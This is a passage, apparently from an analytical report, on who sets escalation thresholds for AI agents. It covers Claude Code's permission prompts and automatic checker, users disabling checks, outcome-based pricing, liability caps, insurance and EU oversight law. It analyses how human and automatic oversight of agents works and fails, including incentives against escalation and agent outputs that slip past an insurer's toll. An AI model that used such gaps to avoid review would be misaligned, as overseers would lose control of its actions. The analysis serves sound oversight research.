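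For a refund, a useful prompt might read "refund $180, returned goods worth $60", so that the clerk only has to compare two numbers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, suggests also showing whether an action can be undone, but warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. The measured gains from showing an action's effects come mainly from automatic checkers, such as those given the results of a trial run. It's still unclear how much the same evidence would raise a human reviewer's catch rate.

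Rewarding reviewers for finding errors helps somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a higher reward than common ones, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Slowing people down is less promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of an image a person hadn't looked at.

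The evidence for planted test cases is stronger. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. In one condition, they added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 real ones. For half of the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered among the real displays. These students found more of the real targets and took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, whereas they had increased in earlier experiments with bursts of frequent targets. Airports already use a version of this method by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, which also lets managers track each screener's catch rate.

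Feedback may also help people who supervise agents. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects participants caught rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

At Becker and colleagues' ratio, the shop would plant 60 fake requests among 300 real ones. At $4 each, they would cost $240, which would pay off if the clerks stopped six more of the 60 real errors in the queue. The shop could also use the planted requests to estimate its clerks' catch rate, which it needs to set the threshold. If the clerks stopped half of the planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 37% and 63%. Someone, probably IT or the vendor, has to make sure that no money is sent when a clerk approves a fake refund, and operations pays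 for the clerks' time.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues asked people to look for two different letters, people got better at finding each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in the planted displays. Clerks who see only oversized refunds in the tests may get no better at noticing a refund sent to the wrong account.

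## Usage records and surveys: who changes the threshold, and in which direction

In experiments, researchers set the threshold in advance and record how people respond, but at work both the people using the product and its vendor can change it. Claude Code has the fullest public record of both kinds of change, because Anthropic published usage figures in 2026 while it moved the product from asking a person to relying on an automatic checker. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which published many of them to justify the move.

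### How users answered the prompts

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users may have become more used to accepting prompts, or the agent may have improved. Anthropic doesn't describe the sample behind either figure.

A 97% approval rate also does not measure how many prompts were false escalations. Suppose users refuse only wrong actions. If they catch every wrong action, 3% of prompts concern one. If they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's trial with paid testers, 22% of prompts do, and users approve most of the wrong actions. Anthropic's view that most prompts concern safe, routine commands is plausible, but the approval rate could be the same if that view were wrong.

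Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code outlines before it edits anything, 13 times the rate for single commands. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than lines of code. But users may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. Soldani (2026) points out in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that approving a plan also switches the session from planning to the mode named in the option the user chose, such as automatic checking. That choice sets the threshold for everything that follows.

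### Users who switched the prompts off

Many users lowered the threshold before the vendor did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, a standing permission for a type of command, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. At some point, 62% of users had skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

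Users could have written narrow rules instead, such as one that allows only a code formatter, but each of those saves few prompts. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health describes maintaining lists of such rules as tedious in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website.

Because the agent asked about nearly everything by default, a large group of users switched to a setting under which it almost never asked. This kind of correction only lowers the threshold. People who can change a threshold that is too high get annoyed and lower it, sometimes much too far, but they have little reason to raise one that is too low because they rarely see the missed errors.

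Experience seems to move the threshold in the same direction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble.

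The heaviest users may have wanted fewer prompts from the beginning, in which case the comparison is partly between different people rather than between stages of one person's learning. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to start about five a day. Anthropic grants that some of the rise may come from users adjusting an ask-first product to suit preferences they already had. The interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. For quick, irreversible actions such as refunds, watching is a weaker safeguard than approving.

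The study also found less human oversight on harder work. On Anthropic's public API, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have far more steps, so approving each one takes more work. The agent, by contrast, stopped for human input more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest, usually to offer a choice of approaches or clarify a vague request. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action.

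### The vendor changes the default

Anthropic introduced the checker, which it calls auto mode, in March 2026 as an option for team customers. Administrators had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

A smaller change came on 1 July, when a new release let the agent continue by itself if the user hadn't answered its question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). Silence then counted as permission, whereas a refund request on Stripe expires if nobody approves it. Anthropic reversed this in early July and made the timer optional, according to the release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*).

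On 14 August, the checker became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud platforms still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month and promised to notify enterprise administrators first. It had released the version that made this switch by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) published *Claude Code Modes Compared*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that, from this release onwards, sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start with the checker on every plan. In late October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

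The effect on a user depended on what that user had done before.

| Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|
| Left the default alone and answered prompts | The checker decides on most actions instead |
| Left the default alone but wrote broad allow-rules | The broad rules no longer apply, and the checker examines those commands |
| Set sessions to skip all checks by default | No change, unless the user accepts an offer to switch |

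The new default is stricter for people with broad rules. People who had chosen to skip every check ran the greatest risk, and their setting did not change. People who had been reading each prompt carefully lost protection, and Anthropic had conceded in March that the checker was "arguably a regression" for them. Users who approved prompts without reading them probably gained protection, because the paid testers stopped so few dangerous commands.

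Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complains that the change may have loosened teams' safeguards without anyone's approval. Ganglani has no figures on how many teams noticed, and Anthropic had announced its plans at length in August. But a company that had never chosen a starting mode did get a new one by installing an update.

IT administrators can overrule all of this by setting the starting mode for the whole organisation or disabling the checker, and users cannot undo either change. At first, if an administrator disabled the checker while a session was using it, that session kept using it. Anthropic had fixed this by late August, according to its *Changelog*.

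As of 12 November, Soldani lists a few cases that still start in the older, manual mode, including organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law and unattended runs, where nobody is present to answer. An unattended run in manual mode refuses any action that would need approval. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) reports that, since a release on 4 December, an unattended run that uses the checker ends with an error if the checker couldn't assess an action. The company's engineers can restore the earlier behaviour with a setting. Both rules favour stopping over risking a missed error, and they can leave the customer with an unfinished job.

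### Who gains from fewer prompts

Developers gain time, and Anthropic gains a product that does more per day. Across all Claude Code usage, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic also says that team and enterprise customers who adopted the checker ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The checker may not explain that difference, because the comparison isn't an experiment and teams that already produced a lot of code may have adopted the checker because they had the most to gain from fewer prompts.

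Longer runs also suit the vendor's business, because customers who pay by usage pay more when the agent works longer. Anthropic says the change makes its newest models more practical to leave running for hours, and it has stopped charging subscribers for the computing the checker uses. In terms of the earlier formula, the vendor took on the small cost of automatic review and spared the customer the large cost of human review. This could well be a good bargain for both, but neither side's savings account for missed errors.

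Some of the human work shifts to reviewing what agents have already done. Claude Code's checker leaves edits inside a project for developers to review later, and Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents deliver finished pull requests for engineers to read. If a team gets 25% more pull requests and its reviewers have no more hours, they have 20% less time for each. In the open-source research mentioned earlier, most of the agents' changes had no recorded review.

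The customers in Vorwerck's article raised the threshold for certain kinds of work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright. One of them, Kai Zhou, uses the checker for all his own coding but approves each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's work in his name. At Garner Health, platform engineering manager Evan Magnussen configured the checker not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, verifies every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

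In each case, someone who knows the work picked a type of action whose errors would be embarrassing or costly and kept the vendor's default for the rest. Panigrahi recommends roughly this, although these are engineers adjusting their own tools rather than managers setting limits for staff. Because Anthropic chose the examples, they show that local tightening is possible but don't show how common it is.

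### Flagged sessions under each mode

Anthropic's most direct evidence from real use is a comparison of sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of them for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

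Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, which makes the comparison less reliable. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and Kunsman follows that advice by switching the checker off around live infrastructure. Sessions with manual approval would then contain more opportunities for severe harm, even if people and the checker were equally good at stopping it. The manual group may also include more sessions with older, more error-prone models, because at launch the checker worked only with Anthropic's newer ones.

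The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of those with the checker, perhaps because the latter run longer and have more chances to trigger a flag over something minor. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, 6.3 of which contain serious harm, and 300 sessions with the checker, 7.2 of which contain serious harm. The checker's apparent advantage disappears once its flagging rate is about 2.6 times the manual rate. Anthropic doesn't publish either rate or the number of sessions it graded.

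The result may still be right, and it agrees with the trial of paid testers, but it is weak evidence on its own. When it changed the default, Anthropic could have settled the question by giving a random half of new accounts the checker a few weeks before the other half and comparing harm across all their sessions.

### Codex and a work-order system

OpenAI's Codex has a similar option. In its Auto-review mode, a separate reviewer agent makes the final decision when an action would cross a set boundary (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). Codex also has a Full Access mode, which Anthropic paired in its tests with running Claude Code without checks.

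Outside programming, published escalation rates are rare. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, report one from software that companies with many shops use to manage repairs, training and other work. The software uses fixed rules, not the agent's confidence, to decide when a person must approve an action. Each of its 85 tools has a basic risk level from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), which is adjusted for each action. The level rises by one if the action affects more than ten items, by one if it reaches into another brand and by one if it can't be undone. It falls by one if the action stays within the user's own shop. Actions that end up at level 2 or above need approval. A medium-risk change (level 1) therefore needs approval if it overwrites published content, but not if it overwrites a draft.

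Over four weeks, the agent made 1,247 calls that changed something. The average escalation rate was 18.3%, and Pan and Hou count 23 false escalations, or 1.84% of all calls. If the average applies to the total, about 228 calls were escalations, and the 23 make up 10% of those. This share isn't comparable to Claude Code's 97% approval rate, because the two figures measure different things. Pan and Hou appear to count cases where a rule misfired. In their example, a manager at headquarters triggered an escalation by looking up stock across brands, because nobody had given that new role permission. An escalation could still be false in the sense used here if the rule worked as written and the approver accepted the action unchanged. "Escalation" in their system can also mean only that the risk level went up, which doesn't always bring in a person.

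In this example, whoever updated the role's permissions, typically a job for IT, moved the threshold. The update ended the unnecessary requests without loosening the rule for anyone else.

In a separate test on 50 tasks, Pan and Hou replaced tools that required exact identification numbers with ones that accept a description such as "downtown branch" and return the likely matches. The number of tasks that needed human help fell from 11 to 3, and the number that succeeded rose from 32 to 44. The company had fewer requests and failures, but waiting time per task rose by 48%.

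### What firms report

Surveys suggest that some firms are now moving in the opposite direction from the vendors, toward keeping human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked firms whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share that already allowed some such changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

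The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at firms without autonomous agents, leaving about 118. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% could be off by nine points either way. This sample wasn't random, because the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July respondents were a separate group.

Plumb considers whether the mix of respondents explains the fall. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. But the share among these decision-makers also fell, from 88% to 61%, so job title can't be the whole explanation. Reported use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Firms rarely adopt tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Firms may have become more cautious, but a drop of 19 points within a month is hard to believe.

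The August answers are more useful as a snapshot. Of all 140 respondents, 27% said their firms already let some low-risk agents change live systems without human review, 20% were working towards it, and 35% ruled it out for now. Among those whose firms test agents before release, 61% said that at least once in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Those failures would be a good reason to keep a person in the process if a person would have caught them, but the survey can't show that.

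The survey answers also describe policy, and they don't show who in the firm set it. A purchasing executive can truthfully say that company policy requires a person to approve every change, even while the developers' own settings let most commands run without approval. The usage records measure those settings. In Claude Code's records, a quarter of sessions began with the approval prompts switched off, although the official default was still to ask.

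## What contracts, prices and law say about who pays

When an agent hands a refund to a clerk, the shop pays for the clerk's time. Under some pricing plans the vendor earns the same amount either way, while under others it loses its fee for the case. Who pays for a missed error depends on the vendor's terms, the shop's insurance and the law.

### Seats, steps, conversations and resolved cases

Salesforce sells its Agentforce agents under several pricing models. *Agentforce Pricing* lists $125 per user per month for unmetered use by a customer's own staff, $500 per 100,000 credits, a flat $2 per conversation, and $2 per resolved case. In September, Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, according to Dina (2026) in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*.

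Salesforce customers use credits to pay for single steps, such as looking up an order. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists a standard step at 20 credits, or 10 cents, and a resolved case at 400 credits. *Salesforce Agentforce Pricing in 2026* (Srivastava, 2026) counts handing over to a person as a billable step, but Salesforce's price list doesn't settle the point. Srivastava co-founded a consultancy that installs Salesforce products. If Srivastava is right, an escalation adds 10 cents to the bill.

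The table shows what the vendor earns from a case in which the agent takes three steps and then either finishes or escalates.

| Pricing | Agent finishes | Agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, per user (staff-facing agents) | No extra charge | No extra charge |
| Salesforce, per step | $0.30 | $0.30 to $0.40 |
| Salesforce, per conversation | $2 | $2 |
| Salesforce, per resolved case | $2 | Usually nothing |
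| Fin, per outcome | $0.99 | Usually nothing |

Zendesk, another large supplier of customer-service software, also charges per resolved case and charges nothing once a person takes over. Companies that rent a model directly often pay by usage, and OpenAI bills them by its own count of that usage. Under usage pricing, a vendor whose agent escalates a case loses only the revenue from the usage that would have followed. If an agent makes a mistake and has to redo the job, the customer pays for both attempts.

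### How a case counts as resolved

Fin counts a case as resolved, and charges for it, if the customer confirms its last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours counts as leaving. Fin cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It also charges nothing if its last message was a question the customer never answered.

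A frustrated customer who gives up and leaves therefore counts as a success, as Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Sher adds that a company can have Fin collect details from a customer who has asked for a person. If the customer stops replying without giving them, Fin counts the conversation as resolved and bills the company, even though the customer never reached a person.

Salesforce can bill for a conversation if it meets three conditions, which one of its executives explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also either end without the customer going to a person or receive explicitly positive final feedback. Salesforce can therefore bill for an escalated conversation if the customer's final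 feedback is explicitly positive.

Silence also counts as a resolution here, after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. When Salesforce (2026) announced this price, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Under the three-part test, the promise covers only customers who tell the agent they are unhappy. The executive conceded to Martin that Salesforce can't see why someone closes the browser tab.

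Zendesk checks more. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a language model that reads the conversation after it ends and judges whether the agent met the request. In May 2026, Zendesk announced that a separate evaluation model would confirm every resolution it bills. This should keep many conversations in which the customer gave up off the bill. But Zendesk both runs the evaluator and collects the fee, and a model that reads only the conversation can't detect that a $180 refund should have been $60.

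### What a fee per resolution rewards

A vendor paid per resolution never earns a higher fee by escalating. If the agent acts and the customer is satisfied, or wrongly believes the problem is solved, the vendor earns $0.99 or $2. If the customer comes back to complain, the vendor at worst earns nothing, the same as for an escalation. Cancelling charges, as Fin does, reduces the fees a vendor earns from bad answers but doesn't impose a penalty for them.

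Any reason to escalate must therefore come from outside the fee, such as the risk of losing the customer. The vendor in the earlier example charged $0.99 per finished case and lost $8 on each error, so it preferred a threshold of 0.88. At Salesforce's price of $2, with the same $8 loss per error, it would prefer 0.75.

The same fee gives the shop, unlike the vendor, a reason to want more escalations. Each escalation costs the shop $4 in clerk's time but saves it the vendor's $2 fee, for a net cost of $2. For a $40 error, the shop's preferred threshold then rises from 90% to 95%, while the vendor's falls. Payment per resolution is popular because it seems to align the two companies' interests, and both do benefit when the agent is good at its job. But the fee widens their disagreement over when the agent should escalate.

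Fin's defaults suggest that vendors don't always act on this incentive. By default, Fin hands frustrated customers to a person without charging, and Sher advises companies to add rules that make these handoffs more frequent. A vendor concerned only with this month's fees would do neither. Still, in February 2026 Fin began following "don't escalate" instructions more reliably, which reduced its unpaid work.

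The charge for a hand-over also depends on where the manager writes the rule. Fin hands over cases for free under a general escalation rule such as "pass refunds over $100 to a person", but charges $0.99 per hand-over if the same sentence is in a Procedure, its term for step-by-step instructions for one kind of task. With 500 such cases a month, the difference is $495. Charging for planned hand-overs removes the vendor's reason to discourage them, but the shop then pays both the vendor and the clerk for a false escalation.

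Billing settings can act as an escalation threshold. Under the plan that Zendesk introduced in August 2024, a company buys an allowance of resolved cases. By default, the agent keeps working after the allowance runs out and Zendesk charges extra. A billing administrator, who may never have seen the support queue, can avoid the charge by pausing the agent instead. All remaining requests then go to staff until the allowance renews, as if the threshold had been raised to 100%.

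The column *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing, because people start to game a measure once money depends on it. In a dispute, Salesforce offers transcripts and session counts so that the buyer can check whether Salesforce applied its rules correctly. These records help catch miscounts, but a wrong answer still counts as a resolution under the rules if the person who asked accepted it without complaint.

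### What vendors' terms leave with the customer

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for its use of outputs and for checking their accuracy, with human review as appropriate. Neither clause specifies how much review is appropriate.

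These clauses suit a person who reads a draft before sending it. An agent working alone acts on its output immediately, so the customer can comply only by choosing in advance which actions must wait for human review. The vendor can therefore set the default threshold for review while the customer remains responsible for whether it was suitable. For example, a business that received Claude Code's automatic checker through an update still had to decide whether its work needed human review.

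The terms also limit what a customer can recover. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic caps its liability to business customers at the fees they paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, revenue and data. ConductAtlas also reports that OpenAI has a similar 12-month limit and that neither side is liable to the other for indirect losses.

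Anthropic's cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses if an outsider sues. But the indemnities that model companies offer their customers mainly concern claims that an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. They don't cover a shopper who received too small a refund or a shop whose agent paid out too much.

### A loss larger than the cap

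Suppose the shop has paid $1,000 a month for over a year for the model behind its refund agent, so the cap is $12,000. Over a holiday weekend, the agent starts refunding whole orders when customers return a single item. It overpays 500 customers by $120 each before a clerk notices. The shop loses $60,000 in refunds and another $20,000 in profit while its returns page is offline.

The terms exclude lost profit, which leaves $60,000 of the $80,000 loss. The shop can recover at most $12,000 of that, so it bears at least $68,000 unless customers return the money. Even the $12,000 is doubtful, because the shop would have to show that the vendor broke the contract, and the contract makes the shop responsible for checking the outputs.

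The first 100 overpayments use up the cap, so the vendor owes nothing under the contract for the other 400. The effect is much as if the vendor had too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, except that the customer has agreed to the cap. New customers have even less protection. If the error came after the shop's first monthly payment, the cap would be $1,000, and the shop would have had little chance to check the agent's work.

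Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A company that charges $12,000 a year can't cover unlimited losses, and it doesn't know whether a given customer's agent writes product descriptions or moves money. Unlimited liability would also give the vendor a reason to make the agent escalate nearly everything. As a compromise, a contract could set a separate, higher limit for actions the vendor's own checker approves, since the vendor controls that decision. Large buyers can try to negotiate this, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard contract.

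### Insurance for agents

Ordinary liability insurance mostly covers claims by other people for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so it wouldn't repay money that the shop's own agent gave away. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would rule out claims arising from almost any use of AI.

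Other insurers sell cover for this risk. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto start-up, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. In one example from the launch, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, which would raise the number of wrong answers per 1,000 from about 50 to 150. The insurance covers the deterioration, and the company still pays for the errors it should have expected. To claim, the company also needs a record of the tool's earlier accuracy, which many companies don't have.

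The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links insurance for agents to an audit against a standard it helped write. An insurer with many such clients could learn how often agents with a given threshold cause a loss, which no client can learn alone. Insurers have published little about this so far.

Insurance creates its own reasons to avoid or seek escalation. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses a policy that charges a toll for each risky action an agent carries out. The company using the agent can avoid the toll if the agent's instruction to its software is malformed, because the software rejects it before the insurer can price it. A naive contract would record this as a safe outcome and charge nothing, so an unreliable model would look cheap to insure. In one of Chen's tests on refunds, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced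 invalid instructions about 36% of the time.

Chen proposes sending these failures to a person and charging the company a fee for each. Let m be the average toll on a successful action, V the value of that action to the company, and C what a failure costs the company in delay and lost work. Failing is more profitable than succeeding if

m > V + C.

A fee of at least m − V − C removes the advantage, where m is the toll, V is the value of a successful action and C is the cost of a failure. If the toll is $5, a successful action is worth $2 and a failure costs $1, each failure leaves the company $2 better off, so the fee must be at least $2. The insurer can't observe V or C, but it knows the toll, so it can charge a fee equal to the toll ($5 here), which is always enough as long as V + C isn't negative.

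The fee would not apply, for example, if an agent prepared a valid refund and stopped because it was unsure. This is sensible, because charging for escalating when unsure would push the agent to act instead. The fee also doesn't compensate anyone for reviewing the failure. In the model, delay and lost productivity are costs only to the company using the agent, and the customer's wait matters only as far as it hurts that company.

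### When the company using the agent pays

Courts and legislators have been fairly clear that a company can't pass the blame to its software. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel.

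Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees, C$812.02 in total.

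The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a chatbot that answered questions rather than an agent that took actions, but its reasoning easily extends to a refund agent. The case also shows that a chat can count as resolved when the answer is wrong. Moffatt got a clear answer and acted on it, so under Fin's current rules the chat would have counted as resolved unless Moffatt had returned to the same conversation. The company that deploys the agent can then owe the customer damages for an answer that earned the vendor a fee.

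California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars the argument Air Canada made. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. In a case about a bad threshold, neither the vendor nor the shop could blame the agent, but the vendor could blame the shop for loosening the threshold and the shop could blame the vendor's default. The court would still have to divide the loss between them.

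The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted in some form, gives companies a direct reason to let people check a transaction before it goes through. Section 10 covers individuals who make a mistake while dealing with another party's automated system. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's system takes the order without offering a chance to review it. The shopper can undo the purchase by reporting the mistake promptly, following reasonable instructions to return the goods, and not using or benefiting from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

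A confirmation screen is a small escalation to the customer, and section 10 puts the risk of the customer's mistake on a company that leaves it out. But the section protects only individuals, not businesses, and covers only their own mistakes. If the shop's agent miscalculates a refund, the ordinary law of contract and mistake applies instead. It is also unclear whether shoppers could use section 10 when their own AI agent made the mistake, because the act was written for human errors.

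### When the maker pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the cost on the vendor. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems supplied over the internet, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the maker doesn't comply.

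Makers also stay responsible for defects caused by updates under their control, so a vendor that loosens an agent's default after the sale could face a claim if the change made the product unsafe. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as a maker itself. Courts will have to decide whether changing an escalation threshold counts as a substantial modification.

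The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent that controls a home's heating lets the pipes freeze, the owner can claim from the maker despite any contractual cap. If an agent deletes a company's database or underpays a refund, the directive gives no right to compensation. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still govern purely financial losses from most agents.

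### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and judging whether people can repay loans. Article 14 requires the provider, roughly the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out.

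Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

Under the two articles, the provider has to make review possible and the deployer has to pay for competent reviewers, but neither article sets an escalation threshold or a minimum catch rate. A lender could have a person approve each refusal and still catch few errors, although it would then be hard to argue that the oversight was effective. The case for letting operations decide is weakest in work such as lending, and the rules partly make up for that weakness. They would not normally cover a shop's refund agent.

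The duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Under that timetable, neither article binds providers or deployers yet. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so they can demand an escalation that neither the vendor nor the deployer chose.

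Breaking the AI Act's oversight rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The fine goes to public authorities, so an applicant who lost a loan because nobody checked the decision has to seek compensation elsewhere.

### The reviewer's hour and the customer's wait

All these liability rules deal with missed errors, and no contract or statute described here offers a remedy for false escalations. Under the standard prices, the most a buyer gets for a false escalation is not being billed for the case. At the 95% threshold in the first example, the shop's agent makes 240 false escalations a day, which cost $960 in clerks' time. At Fin's price, the shop would save about $238 in fees on those cases, leaving it about $720 a day worse off than if the agent had finished them. Missed errors at that threshold cost it less, at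 $280 a day.

A buyer could ask for the charge for false escalations suggested earlier. Salesforce already keeps turn-by-turn transcripts, which the buyer and vendor could use to agree on which hand-overs were unnecessary. The charge would need a matching penalty for missed errors, or the vendor might set the agent to escalate less often.

The customer who waits has even less to claim. Moffatt's award covered the overpaid fare, interest and fees, but not the months spent arguing with the airline. Courts usually compensate for late payment with interest, but at 8% a year, a $60 refund delayed by 14 days earns the customer only 18 cents. Legislators can require more, as the EU did by making airlines pay passengers fixed sums for long delays, but they have not done so for refunds that an agent could have paid at once.

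## Buyers and regulators as threshold setters: military procurement and card payments

Agent vendors' terms don't specify how much human review is appropriate, but two older systems are more precise about their checks. For decades, the US military used written rules for how strictly to inspect each supplier's goods and when to tighten or relax inspection. European law has similar rules for identity checks on online card payments.

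### What the military buyer fixed in advance

The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), known as MIL-STD-105D, was mandatory for the Army, Navy and Air Force. Each of its plans started from an acceptable quality level, the defect rate at which lots should nearly always pass. The contract or an official called the "responsible authority" set this level. It could differ by type of defect, for example 1% for faults that stop a part working and 4% for scratches.

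The supplier knew in advance what quality the buyer would usually accept. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, estimated that a lot at the chosen quality level had an 89% to 99% chance of passing, depending on the sampling plan.

The buyer could reject any defective piece, even from a lot that had passed, and the supplier had no right to knowingly deliver defective pieces. The rules were stricter for critical defects, which could injure someone or stop a ship or missile from doing its job. The buyer could inspect every piece for these defects or require the supplier to do so, and could reject the whole lot if it found one. A shop could apply the same approach to its refund agent by setting a general limit on errors and having a clerk review every payment to a new bank account.

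The supplier had to re-examine every piece in a rejected lot before resubmitting the lot, so the buyer chose the level without paying directly for false rejections.

Nobody had to compare costs to choose a level. In an example by Brown and Rutemiller, 4% of items are defective, and a defective item costs $10 to replace if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later. The total cost per item is $1.36 with sampling under the military plan and $1.60 with inspection of every item. They don't calculate the cost of inspecting nothing, which would be 4% of $30, or $1.20. The buyer is in effect paying 16 cents more per item than it would with no inspection, in return for protection against a sudden rise in defects.

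### How suppliers earned lighter inspection

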